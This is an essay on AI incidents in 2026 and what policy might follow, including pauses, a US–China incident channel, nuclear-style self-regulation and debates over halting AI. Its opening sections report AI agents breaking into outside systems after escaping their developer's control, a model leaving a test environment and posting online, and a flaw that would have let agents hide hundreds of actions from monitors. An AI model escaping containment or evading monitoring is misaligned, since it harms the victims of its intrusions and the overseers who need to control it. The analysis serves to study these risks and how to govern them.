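The incidents very probably caused the pauses. OpenAI gave them as its reason, stopped soon after they came to light, and resumed after making repairs. Their role in the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear, because the model's test results might have delayed it even without the incidents. But OpenAI had just written to dozens of victims, which gave it more reason than usual to take such results seriously.

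Outsiders can easily tell whether a company has released a model, much as they could detect an atmospheric nuclear test. Training is more like an underground test. It happens inside a company's own data centres, where a rival or a government would have trouble telling a paused run from a continuing one. The pauses of 2026 worked without checks on training because each company was repairing its own systems, regardless of what the others were doing. If companies wanted a longer joint pause, each would want to know that the others had stopped.

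OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was dangerous, and had not released a new version. They have now released one, so other companies also benefited from the pause. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

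On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This gives some reason to want a second opinion on OpenAI's judgment. After Three Mile Island, the NRC granted no full-power licence for over a year while it decided what new plants would need, whereas in 2026 OpenAI itself decided what to repair and when the repairs were sufficient.

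### Rivals, promises and chips

The pauses did not stop new models from coming out. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The companies had surely planned these launches before the incidents, so they were probably not escalation. But they show that a company that pauses alone for much longer than 11 days risks falling behind its competitors.

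In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can find dangers, but they do not slow development by themselves. Anthropic could not carry out the proposals that would slow it without the agreement of competitors and governments.

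On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible committee on each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and a company could meet all three requirements without delaying any of its models.

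Trump has shown no sign of wanting more than this. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to watch it" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Later that month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development before 2027, asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed before they regulated the industry. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, which may help her cause, but he could still veto a bill.

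Washington did adopt binding rules on AI that autumn, but they were about chips. They targeted smuggling and stopped Chinese companies from renting the best American chips in other countries' data centres. The rules followed a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a company suspected of diverting chips to China, so the break-ins do not explain them. They have reportedly slowed some Chinese models (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). But one rival imposed them on another, and Chinese companies are responding by building up their own supply of chips. Alibaba is already training its next main model on chips it designed itself.

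Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. American officials reasoned similarly after the first Soviet atomic bomb and after Sputnik. On this reasoning, proof that AI agents can hack real organisations is a reason to build better ones first. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. The controls would keep these tools from foreigners but would not stop Chinese companies from making them.

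### The incident channel so far

The American–Chinese channel is the measure that most resembles a nuclear precedent. The two governments agreed to it on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both official texts. The main difference between them is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Each text has one sentence on the channel. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel would be a confidence-building measure, since it does not limit any AI model.

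The idea was also older than the scare, as the idea for the hotline had been. Ruhl (2024) proposed it in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published in the online journal Lawfare soon after American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI safety. He modeled it on the 1963 hotline agreement and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. He wrote that the two countries could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they had. He expected this to be politically possible because it left aside harder subjects such as chip exports.

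The break-ins' contribution to the agreement is uncertain. The timing fits, since the governments agreed ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their September dialogue on AI as part of a round of trade talks. The leaders may mostly have wanted something to announce at their summit. For this agreement, there is no public record as good as the American working paper of December 1962, which shows diplomats taking an old idea from a disarmament plan weeks after the Cuban crisis.

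The 1963 memorandum settled the cable route, the machines and who would pay for each section, but the September texts contain no comparable details. They are closer to the draft treaties of 1962, in which both superpowers accepted better communications in principle before the crisis. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the governments "are establishing". A week later EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what each side must report or what should happen after a warning.

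Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call for more communication on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention the channel. The next round of the wider AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No account of that round seems to have appeared by early December, so it may have been postponed or taken place without publicity. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

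The Shenzhen meeting also produced an unwritten understanding on military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Unwritten bargains can hold, as one did when Kennedy removed the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but Moscow could check whether those missiles had gone. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to verify, because neither government can easily find out whether an officer in the other's command centre really weighs a machine's advice or just approves it.

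### What an AI hotline would need

For the channel to work, officials have to know what to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. A broad definition would produce too many minor reports, while a narrow one could leave out an incident nobody anticipated. The 1971 agreement dealt with this by naming a few situations that required a message. A similar list for AI could sensibly start with an agent that its developer has lost control of and that may be active in the other country's networks.

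Governments would also have to learn of such an event in time to report it. In the Cold War, the armed forces that might cause an accident answered to the government that would have to explain it. Most AI agents belong to companies. In July, OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could have replied to Beijing immediately but would have had nothing useful to tell it. Each country would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to monitor their agents and report a loss of control quickly. A voluntary accord might be enough for the six firms that signed this one, but it would not cover new firms.

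The recipient also has to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way if AI agents had entered sensitive infrastructure. Such an assurance would be hard to believe because a government behind a real attack would also call it an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim complained and included technical details that helped the victim find and remove the agents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. Even that could be hard, because the details that help a victim stop an intruder may also reveal what the intruder can do.

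A crisis hotline also needs somebody to answer it, and Chinese officials have let American calls go unanswered in several crises. Ruhl admits this, and sees it as a reason to build the habit of using such lines. He also cites a call that seems to have helped. In 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack, General Mark Milley reportedly assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming.

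Making the dialogue part of the trade talks, under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, may help. When angry, Beijing has usually broken off military contacts first, and it has more to lose by breaking off trade talks. But this also ties the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A line staffed around the clock by people outside the trade talks would be safer. At the September summit, the two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and that could provide a second route.

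Speed need not prevent governments from consulting each other during incidents like those of 2026. The July attack lasted about three days, which is enough time for a telephone call. Ruhl imagines a future AI system that seizes resources on the stock markets and tries to enter critical infrastructure, leaving governments only minutes to respond. A hotline would then be of little use unless the two sides had already agreed on what each would do.

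Ruhl's proposal goes further than the September agreement by suggesting that each country could notify the other of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI, as the superpowers agreed to do for some missile launches. This would be much harder to negotiate. A missile launch is visible on radar, so announcing it reveals little, but a rival could learn from notice of a large training run how far ahead the other side was. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes instead that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has also said he expects to exchange practices for testing models before release. If the two governments ever made such tests compulsory, the dialogue would have produced actual restraint. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

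### What an AI version of INPO would need

In an October opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. He calls them hostages of one another, much as Rees described the American reactor operators who set up INPO to inspect each other's plants. Bhardwaj fears that agents will sooner or later shut down something like a power grid or a water system, and that the whole industry will suffer for it.

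An invented example shows why companies in this position might inspect one another. Suppose five AI companies would each lose $2 billion if any one of them had a serious accident. One of them could cut its yearly chance of causing one from 2% to 1% by spending $40 million a year. That would save it only $20 million a year on average, so it has no financial reason to do it. But it would also save the other four companies a total of $80 million a year on average. They therefore have good reason to press it to spend the money, and they could use inspections to check whether it had.

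The example depends on customers and regulators blaming the whole industry. If customers blame only the company that had the accident and move to its competitors, the other four gain from the accident and have little reason to prevent it. American utilities in 1979 mostly had monopolies in their own areas, so they could not take one another's customers. AI companies can, and two of them released new models while OpenAI was repairing its systems. Because a reckless company may push the others to follow it, as Bhardwaj himself says, self-regulation is more urgent but also harder.

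Competition also makes it hard to decide who should inspect AI companies. INPO borrows experienced staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like. But a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see methods worth billions of dollars. Outside organisations such as METR and Redwood are a reasonable substitute, and their review of OpenAI suggests they can find serious faults. They would need to return to check the repairs, as INPO's teams do about every two years. Two years would be far too long for AI, since OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months of GPT-6 Astra. Inspectors would probably have to work inside the companies continuously, as Amodei proposed.

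Every American reactor operator joined INPO within months of Three Mile Island. By mid-September 2026, two AI companies had promised to host outside evaluators. The White House accord covers more firms, but if each chooses and pays its own auditor, nobody will be able to compare their results. A common scheme would need one standard for containing agents and one body of inspectors to apply it. It would also have to deal with Chinese developers, who could probably join only through their own government.

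Peer pressure would still need to be backed by penalties. At Peach Bottom, INPO got the changes it wanted only after the NRC had closed the plant, and reactor owners also face shared liability and insurance premiums. An AI company that ignored its inspectors in 2026 faced no regulator with the NRC's power to shut it down, and the organisation its agents broke into bore most of the cost. Congress could change this by creating a licensing body or, more simply, by making developers pay for the damage their agents do. Insurers would then have a reason to ask what the inspectors had found.

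## The dispute over what an AI disaster would lead to

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, but no American law yet limits how capable their models may become. People who study AI disagree about whether a much worse accident would change that. Some expect it to bring the rules they want, some expect too few rules, and some expect too many. Others doubt that nuclear history can help predict the outcome.

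### The hope for a useful shock

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's AI, is the best-known person to argue that an accident could lead to needed rules. In November 2025 he said that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment" to grasp the danger, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). A year later he compared the Hugging Face break-in to Three Mile Island and predicted that AI's Chernobyl would come by the end of 2027, as Madsen (2026) reports in *AI-godfather slår alarm*. He meant an AI attack that blacks out a power grid or stops the financial system for a week. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* quotes him as saying that the world could recover from such an event, and that it would make people take notice. He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would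 require developers to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before they release it (Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*).

The best argument for this view is that abstract warnings have achieved little. According to a 2022 essay that drew seven lessons for AI from Three Mile Island, politicians are unlikely to do much without a concrete example. After the reactor accident, the share of Americans with no opinion on new plants fell from over 20% to under 10%. People didn't need to understand the technology to fear it. In one newspaper poll, 36% believed that the accident would produce a mushroom cloud. Many Americans already distrust large technology companies, much as many distrusted the nuclear industry in the 1970s, so they might react similarly to an AI accident.

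The essay also found that fear had to be organised to have an effect. Public support for nuclear power was similar in several countries, but its opponents did better in the United States, Germany and Finland, where they had allies in larger movements or in a political party. French opponents had neither. People worried about AI could look for allies, such as people who fear for their jobs, but this would risk making the issue partisan.

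Three Mile Island gives more reason to hope for self-regulation than for new laws. The government restructured the NRC significantly, but according to the 2022 essay, the industry's self-regulation was more effective. The NRC also existed before the accident and could already close a plant. Hinton's agency does not exist, so Congress would have to agree to create it after an AI accident, which is harder to achieve than getting an existing regulator to be stricter.

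### COVID-19 and the warnings nobody heeded

The writer David Chapman and others answer that governments learned little from COVID-19, a far larger disaster. It killed millions of people and cost the world economy enormous sums, yet governments soon lost interest in preventing the next pandemic. These writers doubt that governments would learn more from an AI disaster.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on an online forum about AI risk, replies that most people see a pandemic as a natural event, whereas they can blame a reactor accident on the reactor's owner. It predicts that AI research would nearly shut down if the public could blame one technology company for millions of deaths. Commenters added that pandemic preparation requires governments to spend money visibly, while a ban on a new technology gives up only growth that nobody has seen yet. The anti-nuclear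 movement was also probably much larger than any movement for pandemic preparation.

This reply is fairly convincing about national rules, but only if people can tell who is at fault. One commenter imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, and others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later the evidence points to AI, but the public has moved on and nobody knows which AI it was. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took days to recognise its agents, even though it had its own records.

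The reply also leaves out treaties. Five conditions seem to help a warning shot produce a treaty, and the one AI most clearly lacks is an existing institution. No international body has the technical experts and the authority to bring the United States and China together, as the IAEA brought the Cold War blocs together after Chernobyl. Even with the IAEA, the only promises governments agreed to quickly were ones that required little of them.

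AI incidents before July 2026 give some support to the pessimists. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from that August, lists several that caused little stir:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
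- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment and, without instructions, posted on public web pages.

The Hugging Face attack did much less visible damage than the Mexican one, but American politicians reacted to it within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records.

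The essay suggests that the July incident got attention partly because the companies said it mattered. Lesser-known security firms had revealed the Mexican attack, and Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document. Another possible reason is that the Chinese and Mexican cases had human culprits, so officials could treat them as ordinary crime or espionage, whereas in July an American company had lost control of its own agents. If that difference mattered, officials might respond to a very destructive attack by criminals using AI by hunting the criminals and placing few limits on AI.

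Companies can also keep many warnings to themselves. A Center for a New American Security commentary on the July attack (CNAS, 2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who says companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays inside their own systems. The public may therefore have seen only "the tip of the iceberg".

### The fear of losing the technology

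A third group fears that an accident would bring far too much restraint. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), also from the Washington research organisation CNAS, warns that one large disaster could do to AI what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. It cites statistics linking Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. It opposes both heavy regulation based on speculative fears and reported plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute. Anyone who fears an overreaction has a good reason to support rules that make an accident less likely.

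The 72% figure probably exaggerates the accident's effect. American reactor orders had collapsed by 1975, and Csereklyei found that Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect on construction starts. Futurism quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge warning that AI could suffer the fate of the airship, which was abandoned after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. This precedent has a similar weakness, because aeroplanes began regular passenger flights across the Atlantic two years later and would probably have taken the airship's market soon anyway.

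The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He worries that a short moratorium could become a "de facto permaban" on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares the decision to launch it with stepping into cold water, which a swimmer can resolve to do and still put off every time the moment comes. Whoever is in charge may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, while the old and the sick, who have the most to gain, die in the meantime.

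Bostrom thinks a halt to AI development is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. A disaster seems more likely to produce the first kind of halt. The best nuclear example of a long halt is Italy, which took 39 years to reverse its rejection of nuclear power. Bostrom concedes that competition would probably prevent endless delay of AI unless one country or an international body controlled the timing.

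### The objection that the comparison fails

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that all these forecasts rest on a poor comparison. Hatz lists their main reasons, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks far more than they disagree about what a hydrogen bomb does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on who should pay for AI disasters, accepts Kapoor's related criticism that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is not under central control, does not depend on scarce materials and does not cause distinct catastrophes. The paper therefore compares AI to civilian reactors, and an AI system that escapes human control to a meltdown.

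That comparison also has problems. An AI agent can copy itself to other computers, whereas a damaged reactor stays where it is. Engineers also know roughly how a core melts and how often it happens, but the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear, according to the paper itself.

The way commentators choose precedents also supports the critics' case. Hinton says the Hugging Face attack was like Three Mile Island. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says the Chinese hacking campaign should have been an "AI Sputnik Moment". Sputnik sped up an arms race, while Three Mile Island contributed to power plants being cancelled. If someone can choose either precedent according to how an incident feels, the choice can't help us predict what governments will do next.

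Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that even the differences can be instructive, but that doesn't help with forecasts. A forecaster would learn more by asking what people would lose by giving up the technology and who would fight to keep it.

### Reactors or weapons

| | Reactors | Nuclear weapons | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could replace it | Coal, gas or imported power | Little, if a rival has them | People and older software for many jobs; little for some military and hacking uses |
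| Who could stop it | Utilities, regulators, lenders, voters | National leaders | Companies, investors, governments |
| Who defends it | In the United States, utilities short of money | Armed forces and weapons laboratories | Very rich companies and many security officials |
| What followed a scare | Delays, cancellations and closures | Limited agreements and more warheads | Short pauses and new models |

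AI has much stronger defenders than American reactors had in 1979. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) cites a prediction that investment in AI will reach £3 trillion by 2028, well over a hundred times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a worldwide industry beside one wartime programme, but it suggests how many investors would resist a halt. According to Futurism, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised in 2026 to "accelerate like hell".

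AI also has peaceful uses that bombs lack. When an interviewer asked Hinton whether he would stop AI if he could, he said he didn't know, according to NDTV. He explained that nuclear weapons "are only good for bad things", whereas AI could do great good in health care and education. Because of these benefits, AI has defenders among patients and teachers as well as generals, and a government could restrict one use without giving up the rest.

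An accident could therefore affect different parts of AI differently. If an AI system gave fatal advice in hospitals, doctors could go back to working without it, as utilities went back to coal. A government that believed its rival was building better AI for hacking would have no such alternative. One commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that public pressure limited nuclear power plants far more than it limited the military, so an AI accident might lead to a ban on selling powerful chips to the public while the large laboratories carried on. Bostrom fears that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into military programmes, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.

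Hinton rejects the argument that the West must keep building stronger AI to stay ahead of China, according to Dir.bg's *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*. But the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a slowdown may require leaders to reject that argument too. Boudreaux, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries. He thinks a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

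The most advanced AI therefore already looks more like a weapon to governments, while many commercial products look more like reactors. After a serious accident, governments would most likely impose strict rules on the product that caused it, while work on stronger models continued. A broader halt would be more likely if AI investment had already fallen sharply, because the accident would hit an industry in trouble, as Three Mile Island did.

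### When the harm cannot be undone

The break-even calculation for reactors multiplied a known accident rate by a death toll. Nobody knows the rate of AI disasters that would kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity, or can learn it by counting such disasters afterwards. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares superhuman AI to a plane that takes off with the whole world aboard, never lands, and has to work perfectly forever without a test flight.

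When the possible toll is this large, even a very small probability of it can justify accepting large losses to prevent it. Suppose AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all 8.2 billion people. That is an average of 82,000 deaths a year, more than four times WePlanet's estimate of deaths from the German phase-out from 2011 to 2023. Comparing deaths in this way weighs heavily against closing German reactors, but it could support halting AI despite large losses, if the halt removed the risk.

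Bostrom answers that forgoing superintelligence could be just as harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and most disease. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if nobody aged. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is *x*, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a life, *x* would have to be below about 33%.

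The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, and few people defend either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs two kinds of risk that suggest a middle course. Some risks, such as nuclear war, build up for as long as we are exposed to them, while the risk from a superintelligence comes mostly when it is switched on. Reactor accidents are a risk that builds up, so closing a reactor prevents accidents for every year it stays closed. Halting AI only postpones the risk of switching on a superintelligence, unless someone uses the time to make the systems safer.

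How long to wait then depends on whose losses count. In both rows below, the initial risk from AI is 50%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first row uses Bostrom's basic model, and the second applies Binder's approach with an assumed 0.3% yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity.

| What counts | Cost of waiting another year | Launch when the AI risk falls to | Length of the wait |
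|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people now alive | 2.5% of them die | 19% | 9 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.3% chance of extinction | 3% | 27 years |

Waiting stops being worthwhile when another year of delay does as much harm as good. At a 19% risk, a year of safety work lowers the risk by about two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, and about four fifths of them would have lived if AI had been launched successfully, so the loss is also about two points. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would keep waiting, because by that measure a year's delay loses just 0.3 points.

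Very slow safety progress can reverse the advice in Bostrom's model. If safety work removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, then under his basic formula it would be best to launch at once, even with a 50% risk, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. Anyone who cares about future generations would find that hard to accept.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When he posted the paper online, he warned that it omitted factors that matter to the best timing overall. A critic objected that such a basis for timing obviously shouldn't guide society's decisions. The reply was that governments already use a narrower basis, since they give little weight to foreigners, let alone to people who may live thousands of years from now. Another commenter noted that people alive today also want their children to be happy and the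 world not to end. Counting those wishes would probably lengthen the recommended wait.

Irreversible harm therefore strengthens the case for a halt, but it also makes the case depend on what researchers do during the halt. Bostrom expects the greatest safety gains just after developers have built a highly capable system and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. An accident can happen at any time, and if it led to a halt years too early, people might decide that the halt had been pointless and refuse a later one that would help more.

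### Lapse or permanent ban

Halts in reactor building tend to reinforce themselves, because crews disperse, suppliers close and the next plant costs more. A halt in AI development would probably become harder to maintain, because chips would keep improving for other uses and developers would still have their old models and published methods. If a government banned a training run that costs $1 billion, and the cost of the same result then halved every year, after ten years it would cost just under $1 million and thousands of organisations could afford it. A halt would slow the fall in cost by stopping some research, but it could hardly stop all of it.

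Another commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* thinks the outcome depends mainly on hardware. If anyone could build a dangerous system on an old laptop, a ban would fail as bans on strong encryption did, and that encryption is now in everyday use. If it took special chips that only a few large companies could afford, regulation might be surprisingly effective. Several proposals in Hatz's review therefore treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium and plutonium. This is reasonable for now because the strongest models need huge data centres, but export controls are pushing Chinese companies to make their own chips.

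Competition from rival states would shorten a halt in AI development in any one country. Italy could stop using reactors regardless of what France did, but an American halt would become harder to defend each month that Chinese models improved. Bostrom likes the kind of pause in which a company that is ahead of its rivals spends its lead on safety work. Such a pause ends when the rivals catch up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he puts the current lead at only a few months.

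A verified international ban could last much longer than a national halt, because developers would have nowhere else to go, but it would also be the hardest to negotiate. Bostrom's permanent ban is therefore possible but unlikely, and a national halt that lapses within a few years seems a much greater danger. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 lasted nearly three years before the Soviet Union broke it.

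Progress might be faster after a pause than before it, because developers could use all the chips and methods that had accumulated in the meantime. Society would also have had no practice with intermediate models. Bostrom counts this among the ways a pause could leave the world worse off.

A collapse in investment might last longer than a law, because it could affect many countries at once. Russell puts the chance that the AI bubble bursts at 75% and hopes this would give the world "a decade of respite" to develop safer systems. He still expects human-level AI to arrive eventually. The respite may be shorter than a decade, since governments that regard AI as vital to their security could keep funding it.

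### Hoping for a disaster and preparing for one

Some people who fear AI have openly wished for an accident. John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, has said, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." Such an accident could kill people who never agreed to die for better policy. Someone who believes humanity is otherwise doomed might accept those deaths, but would need to be very confident that it is doomed and that the accident would improve policy.

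There is little basis for confidence that an AI disaster would lead to restraint. In the discussion of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, one participant thought a disaster could as easily speed up dangerous work as slow it down. Congress might accidentally outlaw useful safety research, and researchers might start to consider only whether their work was legal, not whether it was right. The participant also thought that an AI able to kill millions might be able to kill everyone, so a disaster large enough to prompt restraint but small enough to survive might never happen. They strongly advised against trying to cause one.

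Hoping for a disaster can also do harm before one happens. People who put off safety work until a catastrophe proves them right will start too late. If campaigners seem to want an accident, companies and officials will have good reason to distrust their advice on how to prevent one.

People can prepare for an accident without wanting one, as hospitals do when they rehearse for a train crash. Kingdon's work suggests that a proposal has to exist before attention arrives, as it did for the 1963 hotline. For AI, preparation could mean drafting a law on reporting incidents, agreeing on what the American–Chinese channel should carry, or deciding in advance which tests would let a company resume work after a pause. These would be worth having even if no disaster came. CNAS wants policymakers to begin while the warnings are "still just warnings".

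Because *The China Syndrome* shaped how Americans saw Three Mile Island, the 2022 essay suggests that campaigners might release realistic fiction about an AI takeover before an accident happens. This is harder to defend than some other preparation. A film can help people recognise a real danger, but it can also lead them to mistake an ordinary software failure for a takeover, and the policy that follows may then address the danger in the film instead of the cause of the accident.
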